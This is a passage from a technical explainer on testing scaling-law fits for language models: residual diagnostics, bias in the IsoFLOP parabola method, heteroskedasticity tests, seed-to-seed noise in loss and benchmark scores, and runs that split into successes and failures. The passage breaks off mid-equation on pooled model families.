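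The deviations were nearly Gaussian and very small. They shrank from about 0.002 among the smallest models to 0.0004 among the largest, on a measure of loss whose averages were all above 0.21. This is good evidence that the equation captures the effect of training text within the tested range.

The check can't detect an error in the subtracted part that is the same for every model of one size. Deviations from an average must themselves average zero, so such an error would shift that size's average and not show in the plot. Strict white noise also has a constant variance, but these deviations shrank fivefold as model size increased. Either the noise falls with model size or some curve error remains among the small models. Li and colleagues define the deviations as a mixture of measurement noise and curve error, and the check doesn't separate the two.

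### A biased parabola behind a straight line

Residuals can also look perfect when the fitted curve gives the wrong answer. Many laboratories choose a model's size with the IsoFLOP method, another of the three methods in the original Chinchilla paper. A team trains models of several sizes with the same amount of compute and plots loss against the logarithm of size. The points form a U, because very small models lack capacity and very large ones are trained on too little text. The team fits a parabola, takes its lowest point as the best size, and repeats this at several levels of compute. It then fits a straight line through the best sizes on log-log axes and extends the line to recommend a size for a larger budget.

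Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, tested the method on noise-free data from known equations. The U isn't exactly a parabola. If w is the natural logarithm of model size relative to the true best size, the Chinchilla equation at fixed compute gives

excess loss = K(e^(-αw)/α + e^(βw)/β)

where α and β are the exponents for parameters and text, and K depends on compute. One side of the U is steeper than the other unless α equals β, and this pulls the lowest point of the parabola away from the true minimum. K only stretches the U vertically, so the pull is the same at every level of compute.

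The estimated best sizes therefore all miss by the same percentage, so they lie on a straight line with zero residuals and the correct slope, but every size the line recommends is wrong. With the Chinchilla exponents, the recommended amount of text for a larger model was 0.3% too low when the tested sizes ranged from half to twice the best size, and 5.1% too low when they ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size. With exponents in a ratio of three to one, the error reached 23%.

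The residuals from the parabolas themselves show a faint pattern. At 10^20 FLOP, the widest of these parabolas misses the true curve, given by the Chinchilla equation, by at most about 0.01 in loss. Variation between seeds could easily hide a difference that small in a single experiment.

A second bias arises when the tested sizes are not centred on the best one. If this offset changes as compute grows, the slope is wrong too. Using data from Meta's Llama 3 models, Czech and colleagues found that the parabola method gave a recommended amount of training text about 60% higher than a direct fit of the whole equation. They estimated that following it would waste 6.5% of the training compute, worth about $1.4 million. Removing off-centre points and compute levels with very little curvature eliminated nearly all the disagreement, so the experiment's layout mattered far more here than unequal exponents.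 The estimate of wasted compute assumes that the directly fitted equation is correct.

### Limits of clean residuals

These tests have little power on small datasets. In the five-scale example, a team with runs only at x = 3, 3.5 and 4, and noise of 0.011 in ln L, would need about 175 runs at each scale for an 80% chance of detecting the bend. With one run at each of the three scales, RESET can't work, because a line plus one squared term has three parameters and fits the three points exactly.

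Some analysts enlarge a dataset by counting several checkpoints (saved copies of a model at different points in training) from one run as separate results. But a run that is unusually good at one checkpoint is usually unusually good at the next too. If m results all have correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of m/[1 + (m - 1)ρ] independent results. For twenty checkpoints with a correlation of 0.9, that is about 1.1 independent results.

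Treating checkpoints from one run as independent replicates can make a correct curve fail the lack-of-fit test. Suppose separate runs differ with a standard deviation of 0.01, while neighbouring checkpoints within a run differ by only 0.001. If an analyst uses three late checkpoints from one run at each scale, the pure-error estimate will include only the variation between checkpoints, and F will be about 300 even if the curve is exactly right. Treating each run as a single unit, in both the test and the bootstrap, avoids this.

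Residuals may not show errors in the inputs. Schaeffer and colleagues used a standard formula to recalculate the sizes of the 50 models listed in the Chinchilla paper from their architectures. All 50 differed from the published sizes, by up to 15.2%, yet the fitted constants barely changed. An error of the same percentage in every size would leave the residuals unchanged.

Small residuals don't necessarily determine the constants. Czech and colleagues showed that, for one set of noise-free data, changing A or B in the Chinchilla equation near the best fit hardly altered the sum of squared residuals. Rival equations can be just as hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues chose parts of Farseer by taking the formula with the smallest residuals from a small set of candidates, and its error was only 2% below that of the next best.

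Revising the equation until the residuals look clean is a misuse of them, because the resulting curve can still forecast badly. In the five-scale example, adding a squared term in x to the straight line cuts the largest residual from 0.061 to about 0.010. But the new curve reaches its lowest point at x = 3.85 and then rises, so it predicts that more compute beyond that point makes models worse. At x = 6 it gives a loss of 2.02, while the true law gives 1.72. With five scales, a fourth-degree polynomial would pass through every average and leave no lack of fit to test.

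An analyst can also remove a pattern from the residuals by changing the experiment. McCourt and colleagues used conservative training settings partly because better-tuned ones, which slightly improved the large models, produced systematic departures from the usual scaling law. That choice is reasonable for comparing error rates under one recipe, but it makes the good fit at an error rate of zero weak evidence that the usual law holds for better-tuned models.

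Results that weren't used to choose the equation give a fairer test. Li and colleagues left several larger models out of the fit for this purpose, including one about four times the size of the largest model in the fit.

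## How is changing variance tested, and what does a positive result mean?

The lack-of-fit F test, the standard version of RESET and the usual formula for a forecast interval all assume that the noise has the same variance at every scale. Most tests of this assumption use squared residuals. If the fitted curve is wrong, those residuals include the curve's error as well as the noise.

### Comparing the two ends

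Stephen Goldfeld and Richard Quandt proposed a simple test in 1965. The analyst sorts the runs by compute, drops a group from the middle, and fits a separate line to the runs at each end. The statistic is

F = [RSS_high/(n_high - p)] / [RSS_low/(n_low - p)]

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals in a group, n is its number of runs and p is the number of constants in each line. With constant noise, F should be close to 1. As Kotekal and Kundu (2023) note in *Optimal heteroskedasticity testing in nonparametric regression*, the test suits only variance that changes with one variable chosen in advance. It can miss noise that is high at both ends and low in the middle, or the reverse.

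In the five-scale example with three runs per scale and noise of 0.001 in ln L everywhere, dropping the middle scale leaves two scales at each end. A straight line can pass through the averages at any two scales, so fitting each end separately leaves no curve error, and F is close to 1. This correctly reflects the equal noise but doesn't show that one line can't fit the whole range. The test is also weak with so few runs, because F must exceed 6.4 to be significant at the 5% level. If the noise among the large runs had twice the standard deviation, the test would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

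Fitting separate lines to the small and large models doesn't always remove the error caused by fitting a straight line to a curve. With seven scales, from x = 0 to x = 6, dropping the middle one leaves three at each end. The true curve bends much more among the small models, so their mean squared residual is about 75 times that of the large models, and an analyst would conclude that small runs are far noisier.

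### Regressing the squared residuals

Trevor Breusch and Adrian Pagan published a more flexible test in 1979. They assumed that the variance is σ²h(γz), where z is a variable that might affect it, such as log compute, and h is a smooth function. If γ is zero, the variance is constant. The analyst doesn't have to know h, because the same statistic works whether the variance grows linearly or exponentially, as Martín (2023) explains in *Robust and efficient Breusch-Pagan test-statistic*.

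To run the test, the analyst fits the curve, squares each residual, and regresses the squares on z:

e² = γ₀ + γ₁z + error

This second fit is called the auxiliary regression. Breusch and Pagan's original statistic assumes normally distributed noise, which fixes how much squared residuals should vary by chance. If large deviations are more common than under a normal distribution, the test gives too many false alarms. With Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, a nominal 5% test would wrongly reject constant variance more than 20% of the time in large samples.

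Roger Koenker corrected this in 1981 by estimating the variation of the squared residuals from the data. His version of the statistic is

nR²

where n is the number of runs and R² is the share of the variation in squared residuals that the auxiliary regression explains. If the variance is constant, nR² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each variable in the auxiliary regression. With one variable, it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. Chance alone gives an R² of about 1/n, so nR² stays near 1 however many runs there are.

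With log compute as z, Koenker's test detects variance that mostly rises or mostly falls with compute. The analyst can also use release date as z, or indicators for model families to test whether some families are noisier than others. The test has little power if the variance isn't strongly related to the chosen variables, as Li and Yao (2015) point out in *Testing for Heteroscedasticity in High-dimensional Regressions*.

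In *A Heteroskedasticity-Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimator and a Direct Test for Heteroskedasticity*, White (1980) compared two estimates of the uncertainty in the fitted constants, one that assumes constant variance and one that doesn't. If the variance is constant, they should roughly agree. In practice, the test is another auxiliary regression, this time of the squared residuals on the inputs, their squares and their products. With log compute (x) as the only input, the regressors are x and x², and the 5% threshold for nR² is 5.99. The squared term lets the test detect noise that is high at both ends of the compute range, which Koenker's test with x alone can miss.

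White's test needs many more terms when the fit has many inputs, as a pooled fit with a separate constant for each family would. Li and Yao simulated the test with 25 inputs and 500 observations. It should have rejected constant variance 5% of the time when the variance really was constant, but it did so only 0.16% of the time. A test that rejects this rarely will usually miss real changes in variance too. Martín notes that all these tests are also sensitive to outliers. A single failed training run can therefore decide the result.

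### A false alarm from constant noise

Koenker's and White's tests both use residuals from one curve fitted to the whole range. In the five-scale example, the squared residuals from the straight line are about 0.0038, 0.0015, 0.0031, 0.0003 and 0.0026, and they are almost entirely curve error. A regression on x explains 17% of the variation in these squares, and including x² raises that to 39%. More runs at each scale would leave both percentages almost unchanged, because the curve misses every run at a given scale by nearly the same amount. The test statistics therefore grow in proportion to the number of runs.

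| Runs per scale | Total runs | Koenker's statistic (threshold 3.84) | White's statistic (threshold 5.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 2.55 | 5.80 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.40 | 7.74 |
| 5 | 25 | 4.24 | 9.67 |

With three runs per scale, neither test rejects constant variance, and the lack-of-fit F statistic for the same runs is about 11,000. An analyst who looked only at the two variance tests might wrongly conclude that the curve fits. With five runs per scale, both tests reject constant variance, although the noise is the same at every scale. The original Breusch-Pagan statistic would be about 0.6 with 25 runs, because these residuals vary less in size than normally distributed noise would.

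The layout of the experiment can even reverse the apparent trend when the law and the noise stay the same. With equal numbers of runs, the slope in Koenker's auxiliary regression is negative, which suggests that larger models are more predictable. With the earlier layout of thirty small runs and two large ones, the slope is positive, which would suggest that larger models are less predictable, and the statistic is 6.8, with a p-value just under 0.01.

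Statisticians have long known about this problem. As Kotekal and Kundu explain, White himself warned that his test requires a correctly specified model, so a rejection means that the variance changes or the model is wrong. The SAS software manual *Testing for Heteroscedasticity* likewise includes assumptions about the model's specification in the hypothesis that the test can reject. *Robust tests for ARCH in the presence of the misspecified conditional mean* (2019) cites a 1999 result by Robin Lumsdaine and Serena Ng that tests for variance that depends on recent shocks reject constant variance too often when the average is modeled incorrectly.

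### Pooled groups and uncertain compute

A test can also reject constant variance because the data mix unlike groups. *Robust Tests for Heteroskedasticity in Nonparametric Regression under Covariate-Dependent Higher-Order Moments* (Feng and Song, 2026) tested whether the variance of log weekly earnings changed with height among 6,649 British employees aged 33, using tests that don't assume an equation for the average. The p-value for everyone together was 0.0002, the lowest the procedure could produce, but the p-values were all above 0.4 when men and women were tested separately.

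The proportion of men changes with height, so a difference between men's and women's average earnings can make the variance of pooled earnings change with height even if the variance within each sex is constant. Pooling model families could produce the same pattern if the mix of developers changes with compute. Feng and Song caution that their result doesn't prove that either group has constant variance, or that pooling explains the whole difference. To check a pooled fit of AI models, an analyst should repeat the variance test after giving each family its own curve, though a failure to reject constant variance will mean little if each family has only a few models.

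Errors in the horizontal variable can also make the scatter appear to change. *Testing Heteroskedasticity Under Measurement Error* (2026) warns that conventional tests can easily mislead researchers who ignore such errors. A wrong estimate of a developer's compute moves the point sideways, which adds much more to the residual where the curve is steep than where it is flat. In the five-scale example, a typical error of 0.2 powers of ten (a factor of about 1.6) would add a spread of about 0.05 in ln L at x = 0, but only 0.005 at x = 4. The points would therefore seem much more scattered among small models, even with the correct curve.

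### Tests that allow for a wrong curve

Lee's (1992) test, in *A Heteroskedasticity Test Robust to Conditional Mean Misspecification*, estimates the average at each point without assuming an equation for it, using nearby observations and giving closer ones more weight. It takes residuals from that estimate, so a badly chosen equation can't distort them. The test statistic still has a chi-squared reference distribution. According to Sung, Barber and Walker (2019) in *Calibration of Inexact Computer Models with Heteroscedastic Errors*, the test can detect only variance with a linear specification.

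Holger Dette and Axel Munk proposed another test, which works without estimating the average. It sorts the observations along the horizontal axis and subtracts each result from the next. If the curve is smooth and the points are close together, the average hardly changes between neighbours, so the difference is nearly all noise. With constant variance σ², each squared difference averages 2σ². The statistic compares products of separate squared differences with the square of their overall average to test whether the noise is larger in some places than in others.

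These tests need many closely spaced runs. With one run at each of the five scales, ln L differs between neighbouring runs by about 0.20, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.03, and nearly all of each difference comes from the curve rather than noise. The local-average method has a similar problem at the largest scale, where all the neighbours are smaller models with higher losses, so the average will be too high unless the runs are closely spaced or the method corrects for the slope.

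Simulations show roughly how many observations these tests need. Feng and Song let the noise variance rise sevenfold across the data. The better of their two tests for this pattern detected the rise 66% of the time with 100 observations and 95% with 200. When the variance only tripled, the figures were 34% and 64%. The best test depends on the pattern. When the variance fell and then rose again, between the same extremes as in the sevenfold case, the same test detected the change 69% of the time with 200 observations, while an older test by Zheng detected it 99% of the time.

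Aubin and Leoni-Aubin (2010), in *A longest run test for heteroscedasticity in univariate regression model*, propose a test that assumes even less. It doesn't require the curve to be smooth, though it still needs residuals from some estimate of the curve. The test marks each squared residual as above or below the median and looks for an unusually long streak of one kind. When the noise standard deviation grew 2.7-fold across the data, the test detected the change 16% of the time with 50 observations and 25% with 100, and many scaling experiments have fewer runs than that.

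With replicates, the analyst can subtract each scale's average instead of a fitted curve. Levene's test then compares the typical size of the deviations at different scales, and the Brown-Forsythe version uses medians to reduce the effect of outliers. But a standard deviation estimated from three normally distributed runs is uncertain by about 50%, and one from ten runs by about 24%. Sung and colleagues cite recommendations of at least five or ten replicates at each point for estimating how noise varies, but say this is impractical in many applications.

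### Why the curve comes first

Tests of the curve often assume constant variance, and tests of the variance usually assume the right curve. The second assumption does more harm when it is wrong. If the curve is right but the variance changes, ordinary least squares still approaches the true constants as the data grow, though its estimates are less precise than they could be. If the curve is wrong, the variance test may be misleading however many runs there are, and adding runs can make a false positive more likely.

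The analyst should therefore choose the curve first, using a test that stays valid when the variance changes. *A Consistent Heteroskedasticity Robust LM Type Specification Test for Semiparametric Models* (Korolev, 2018) develops one. The test adds a growing number of flexible terms to the fitted equation and checks whether the residuals are related to them. RESET can also be adapted to allow for changing variance.

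Once the residuals show no pattern in their average, the analyst can test their variance. In the five-scale example, adding a floor to the equation removes the curve error. Koenker's statistic then averages about 1 and White's about 2, as they should with constant noise. If the tests still reject constant variance after the curve error is gone, and errors in compute and differences between families can't explain it, the analyst has much better evidence that the noise itself changes. The analyst then refits the curve with the variance modelled and rechecks the residuals, since the new weights may move the curve.

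### Remedies and what they leave unrepaired

Robust standard errors, which White popularised, are the mildest remedy. They leave the fitted curve alone and change only the stated uncertainty of its constants. For the slope of a straight line, the estimated variance is

Σ(x_i - x̄)²e_i² / [Σ(x_i - x̄)²]²

The robust standard error weights each squared residual by its position in the range, so noisy runs at the ends, which affect the slope most, add the most uncertainty. But the formula treats error from fitting the wrong curve as if it were noise. In the five-scale example with fifteen runs, the robust standard error of the slope is 0.0095, compared with the ordinary 0.0093. The 95% interval for the fall in ln L per power of ten of compute is 0.083 to 0.125. At x = 4, the true curve is falling by only 0.025 per power of ten, and the forecast for x = 6 is as wrong as before.

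The theory behind robust standard errors also applies only to large samples, as *Valid Heteroskedasticity Robust Testing* notes. *On Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests* (2013) shows that in some designs the worst-case rate of false rejections reaches 100%. A lone run at the largest scale often causes problems because it pulls the fitted line toward itself, which makes its residual too small. With thirty small runs and two large ones, the expected squared residual at x = 4 is 28% too small even if the noise is constant and the curve is right. Robust standard errors for the constants don't measure how widely a new run will scatter around the curve, so they don't correct a forecast interval.

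Weighted least squares changes the fitted curve as well. It divides each squared residual by the variance of the noise at that point, so precise results count for more. This gives more accurate constants if the curve and the variances are right. Sung and colleagues prove that when the curve is wrong, the weights generally lead to different constants than the best unweighted fit, even with unlimited data and known variances. In one simulated dataset with a deliberately wrong model, the best value of a constant was -0.179, and weighted least squares gave -0.278. Their method, which models the curve error and the changing noise together, gave -0.173.

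Weighting can also make a forecast worse. Suppose that runs at the two largest of the five scales are about three times as noisy as the others, so they get a tenth of the weight. The straight line then follows the small models more closely, and its forecast for x = 6 drops from 1.36 to 1.16, further below the true 1.72. If the two largest scales are instead less noisy and get ten times the weight, the forecast rises to 1.45. Weighted and unweighted fits should roughly agree when the curve is right, so a large disagreement is a warning that the curve is wrong.

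A forecast interval at a new scale needs an explicit variance function, because weights at the tested scales don't say how noisy a larger run will be. One common choice is

ln σ²(x) = γ₀ + γ₁x

The analyst fits the curve and the variance function together by minimizing the sum of ln σ²(x) + e²/σ²(x) over all runs, where e is a run's residual and σ²(x) is the variance predicted at scale x. The first term penalizes large variances, so the fit can't explain every residual as noise. The second penalizes residuals that are large for their predicted variance. If the curve is right, this can give intervals that widen or narrow with scale as they should. With the wrong curve, the fit counts some of the curve's error as noise, which produces a wider interval around the wrong forecast. The variance function must also be extrapolated, and small experiments may not reveal how it behaves at larger scales.

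Clustered standard errors allow for model families whose members tend to miss the curve in the same direction. The formula adds up the runs' contributions within each family before squaring, so errors that agree don't count as independent evidence. With ten families of five models each, and a correlation of 0.8 between residuals in the same family, the standard error of the curve's average height roughly doubles. The method needs a fair number of families to be reliable, however many models each contains. It still describes a single pooled curve, so a forecaster can't use it to tell whether the next model belongs to a family that usually does better than average.

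### How often scaling-law papers test the variance

Formal variance tests seem to be rare in published scaling-law research. More often, researchers plot residuals or compare their typical size between groups. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), a study of language models that reuse the same layers several times, fitted one equation to 116 runs with four architectures. The typical residual was between 0.009 and 0.011 for every architecture. This is good evidence that no architecture is much noisier than the others, but because these figures are averages, the size of the residuals could still change with compute within each architecture.

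*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) estimated hundreds of scaling laws with squared errors, then repeated the analysis with the Huber loss and found the same trends. This suggests that outliers didn't cause those trends. The comparison doesn't test whether the variance changes, since neither method lets the expected size of a residual depend on scale.

*Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024) measured how much adding one training example changes a model's performance at different dataset sizes. The researchers fitted one power law to the average effect and another to its variance, because the measurements were noisiest for small datasets. They wrote that they had not seen this approach in the scaling-law literature. They needed the variance model to estimate the average correctly and used it only for that.

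*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), from a neighbouring field, studied language models that grade written summaries and applied the standard Breusch-Pagan and White tests to two datasets. Both tests rejected constant variance for every grading model and all four measures of quality, with p-values below 10^-12. The residuals came from ordinary linear fits, so the rejections could reflect changing noise, a curve in the true average that a straight line misses, or both.

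## Do identical training runs become less predictable at larger scale?

The most direct test is to train models of several sizes, each with several random seeds. Few teams can afford this, and most that do it use small models. Even then, they can detect only large differences in spread. With ten runs at each of two sizes, the standard deviation across seeds at one size has to be about twice that at the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

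### Seed noise in loss

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu et al., 2026) reports training a 50-million-parameter model five times. The final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.0027. Some of that variation could come from the choice of held-out text, and the team estimated this sampling error at 0.00063 from the variation among 204,800 test sequences. Subtracting its variance left a seed noise of 0.00267. The subtraction may remove too much, because an unusually easy sample would lower all five losses together rather than spread them apart, but it barely changes the estimate here.

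Ajroldi and colleagues also found that the standard error of the loss falls as models grow. This standard error measures only the uncertainty from using a finite test set, not seed noise. It falls because a larger model's loss varies less from one test sequence to the next, which makes its average over the same sequences more precise. The team measured seed noise at only one model size, so we can't tell from their data whether it changes with scale.

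Two other studies give figures for larger models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the starting parameters and the order of the training text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained on three separate samples of text, at several batch sizes (the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates).

| Study | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Runs | Standard deviation of loss |
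|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 50 million | 6 billion | 5 | 0.0027 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | 200 million | 5 | 0.0082 |
| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 1.5 billion | 1 billion, repeated 12 to 20 times | 3 per setting | 0.0002 to 0.0032 |

The noise doesn't rise steadily with size, but the recipes differ too much for the table to establish a trend in either direction. Training settings seem to matter at least as much as size. Ajroldi and colleagues found up to three times as much seed noise with a high learning rate (which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters) or a small batch. Among the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the noisiest setting had the largest batch, but it also had the highest learning rate.

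In the 300-million-parameter study, changing only the starting parameters gave a standard deviation of 0.0076, and changing only the order of the text gave 0.0072. If the two effects were independent, changing both would give about 0.0105, more than the 0.0082 observed. With five runs, each estimate is uncertain by about a third, so the gap could be due to chance. But the result fits earlier findings that a small disturbance of any kind is enough to produce most of the variation.

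All these figures are well below the 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020. Seed noise of 0.003 would be only about 3% of the fall in loss that the Chinchilla equation predicts between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. On a plot of log excess loss, though, it would still seem to grow with scale.

### Sensitivity to training settings

Models of the same size also differ because their developers chose different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings (hyperparameters). Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured this by training models with randomly drawn settings. They recorded loss in bits per character, which uses base-2 logarithms and averages over characters instead of tokens. The share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. To have a 95% chance of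 at least one result that close, a team would need 37 random draws at the smaller size and 10 at the larger.

This effect is far larger than seed noise. If a token averages four characters, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.28 in loss per token, roughly a hundred times the seed noise that Ajroldi and colleagues measured. The effect also shrinks with scale, so uneven tuning should make losses scatter more among small models than among large ones. The exact percentages depend on the range of settings the team searched, because a wider range would include more bad ones.

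Poor tuning can hide a scaling law. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to the best results from hyperparameter searches of different sizes. With 4 settings per model size they saw no law, and with 64 they saw one that extrapolated poorly. They needed 256 to get an accurate fit. An analyst who mistook the scatter in the smaller searches for seed noise would conclude that small models are inherently erratic, when better tuning would have removed most of the scatter.

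Large training runs have been reported to become unstable with the same settings that worked for small ones. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced these instabilities in small models by raising the learning rate, and found that the remedies used for large models worked there too. In two cases they could predict an instability before it appeared, from how quantities inside the model grew with scale. The right small experiments can therefore predict some of the failures that appear in larger runs.

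### Seed noise in benchmark scores

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine new seeds to an existing run at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. This gave ten runs per size, all with about 300 billion tokens of text. They measured accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and found it generally consistent across seeds. On four of the eight, though, every model did no better than guessing, and agreement among models that are guessing says little about how predictable an ability will be once they have it.

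Only two of the fifty runs were outliers in accuracy. Both were at the largest model size, 410 million parameters, and they were the only runs whose training loss spiked. If two of the fifty runs failed at random, both would be at the largest size about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence that larger runs fail more often, especially as nobody planned the comparison in advance. A developer would also see a loss spike during training, so this kind of failure need not be a surprise at the end.

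Runs with similar scores can still give quite different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs question by question using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa ended at about 0.5. On a four-option question where chance agreement is 25%, that means two models choose the same answer about five times in eight.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used five of the ten seeds at each size to measure how far the models' predictions differed during training. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the probabilities that two models assign to the next token, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. Early in training, the models became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. Their predictions then diverged sharply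 as they began to use context, even though their losses kept falling. After about 2,000 training steps, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest models did not and finished about as far apart as they had started.

Within this range, then, larger models' predictions are more consistent across runs. The remaining disagreement was greatest for rare words and for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Average loss could therefore be stable across runs even if the models have learned different things about uncommon subjects. Since these are the same models as in *PolyPythias*, the two studies are not independent evidence about scale.

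Evidence from models above 410 million parameters is thinner. Allen-Zhu (2025) found in *Physics of Language Models* that changing the random starting parameters or data order could move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times on 210 billion tokens, changing only the starting parameters. The standard deviation of the final score was 0.12 points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a passage, and 0.39 on PIQA, which tests physical common sense. It was 1.75 on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and 2.04 on COPA, which has 100 questions, but having so few questions adds noise to the scores.

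The range among ten runs is typically about three standard deviations, so swings of 2 to 4 points suggest a standard deviation of roughly 1 point. Most of the 7-billion-parameter figures are below that. The two studies used different data and benchmarks, so comparing them doesn't establish a trend, but they don't suggest that noise grows with size. Madaan and colleagues also found that the spread stayed roughly constant during training while scores rose.

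Average scores over several benchmarks vary less between training runs than scores on a single benchmark. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a baseline model trained with three different seeds had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the same three models differed by 1.6 points. The technique under study seemed to improve BLiMP scores with one seed and lower them with another.

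The 7-billion-parameter runs averaged 25.9% on the standard version of MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question. That is close to guessing, so the runs can't show whether identical models start to improve at the same point in training. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the same mixture of text, its score jumped at around 800 billion tokens. They trained that model only once, so nobody knows whether the scores of ten runs with different seeds would have jumped at the same point.

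### Runs that split into two groups

The best evidence that identical runs can become less predictable comes from tasks where scores jump like this. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at every model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed. With enough layers, some models learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others of the same size did not, with few results in between.

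As the models grew further, the share of successful seeds rose gradually, but the most common score jumped abruptly at the size where successes began to outnumber failures. A researcher who trained one model per size could see gradual or sudden improvement, depending on the seeds.

The results still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. They made the change because accuracy scoring counts an answer as wrong if a single digit is wrong, which could have created the split.

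They looked for the same pattern in real language models. They took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 10% of the text, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring 25% or above. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or higher.

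Here "success" mostly meant giving an answer in the right format, because guessing achieves 25%. The larger model also made five passes through the data and the smaller one two, so size is not the only possible reason the split disappeared. More usefully for forecasters, the smaller models' loss on the MMLU questions was also split, even though their training loss formed a single smooth peak. Low seed noise in training loss therefore doesn't guarantee low seed noise in a particular ability.

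In another experiment, the split between seeds appeared as models grew. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. They then used new sentences to test which rule each model had learned. Models with three layers scored around 70%. With six layers, most models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Each larger model applied one rule consistently, but the seed affected which one.

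A simple mixture shows what this does to the spread. Suppose failed runs always score 10%, successful runs always score 90%, and p is the chance of success. Then

average score = 10 + 80p

standard deviation = 80√[p(1 - p)]

The table also gives the usual 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations.

| Chance of success | Average score | Standard deviation | "95%" interval | Runs inside it |
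|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 | 17.4 | -20 to 48 | 95% |
| 0.20 | 26 | 32.0 | -37 to 89 | 80% |
| 0.50 | 50 | 40.0 | -28 to 128 | 100% |
| 0.80 | 74 | 32.0 | 11 to 137 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 86 | 17.4 | 52 to 120 | 95% |

As the chance of success rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the standard deviation more than doubles, then falls again as the chance rises further. An analyst whose largest models are in the middle of this transition would see spread growing with compute and might expect it to keep growing, even though it would shrink if the chance of success continued towards 1. That rise is not guaranteed. In the grammar experiment, some seeds still learned the wrong rule from the most favourable training data.

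A curve for the average with symmetric errors describes these results badly, even if the average and standard deviation are exactly right. At the midpoint it forecasts a score of 50%, which no run ever gets, and its 95% interval includes every possible score. When the chance of success is 0.2, the interval stops just short of 90% and misses every successful run. When the chance is 0.05, the interval contains 95% of runs, but the runs outside it all produce models far more capable than forecast, which is the most serious kind of error for a laboratory planning safeguards.

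The forecast has to give both outcomes and their probabilities, for example a 20% chance of scoring about 90% and an 80% chance of scoring about 10%. Changing the width of the interval can't convey this. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that forecasters should predict the chance of success and the score of a successful run separately.

Estimating that chance takes many seeds. If it is 0.05, three runs will all fail 86% of the time, and ten runs 60% of the time. A team with three seeds per size will usually see almost no spread among its small models, and a variance function fitted to those models will give an interval that is far too narrow for a larger model in mid-transition.

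### Models that developers train only once

No published set of replicates comes close to the scale of a frontier model. Each of the ten 7-billion-parameter runs took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP. Training Chinchilla in 2022 took nearly 70 times as much.

The last few checkpoints of a single large run can partly substitute for repeating it, because they show a developer which benchmarks are noisy without further training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last few checkpoints of a single run. The correlation was strong, with an R² of 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order.

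Heineman and colleagues used smaller models to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks. The forecasts tended to be worse on tasks where the larger model's scores varied more across its last 30 checkpoints, with an R² of 0.43. Noise in the final model thus accounts for less than half of the variation in forecast error between tasks.

A strong correlation across benchmarks doesn't mean that the standard deviation across one run's last checkpoints equals the standard deviation across seeds, and the relation may change above 1 billion parameters. The checkpoints would probably also fail to show a split in which some seeds succeed and others fail, because the last checkpoints of one run are likely to be all successes or all failures.

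For loss, the available replicates give little reason to expect that a frontier run with well-chosen settings will be much noisier than a small one. For an ability that models are only beginning to acquire, small replicates are a poor guide, because the noise depends more on how far the transition has gone than on model size. A developer could imitate the Qwen experiment by resetting part of a trained model and retraining it many times, which takes far less compute than repeating the whole run. But the copies would share most of what the original run learned, which could hide differences that independent runs would show. The damage from resetting could also create a split between copies that full training would not.

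## Why do models trained with the same compute score so differently?

Two models trained with the same compute can differ in their training recipes, including post-training (the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant). In a fit that pools models with different recipes, these differences can make scores spread more widely as compute grows, even if the curve has the right form and repeated runs of the same recipe would score nearly the same.

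### How pooled families fan out

Suppose that the score of a model from family f is

score = (a + u_f) + (b + v_f)x + e

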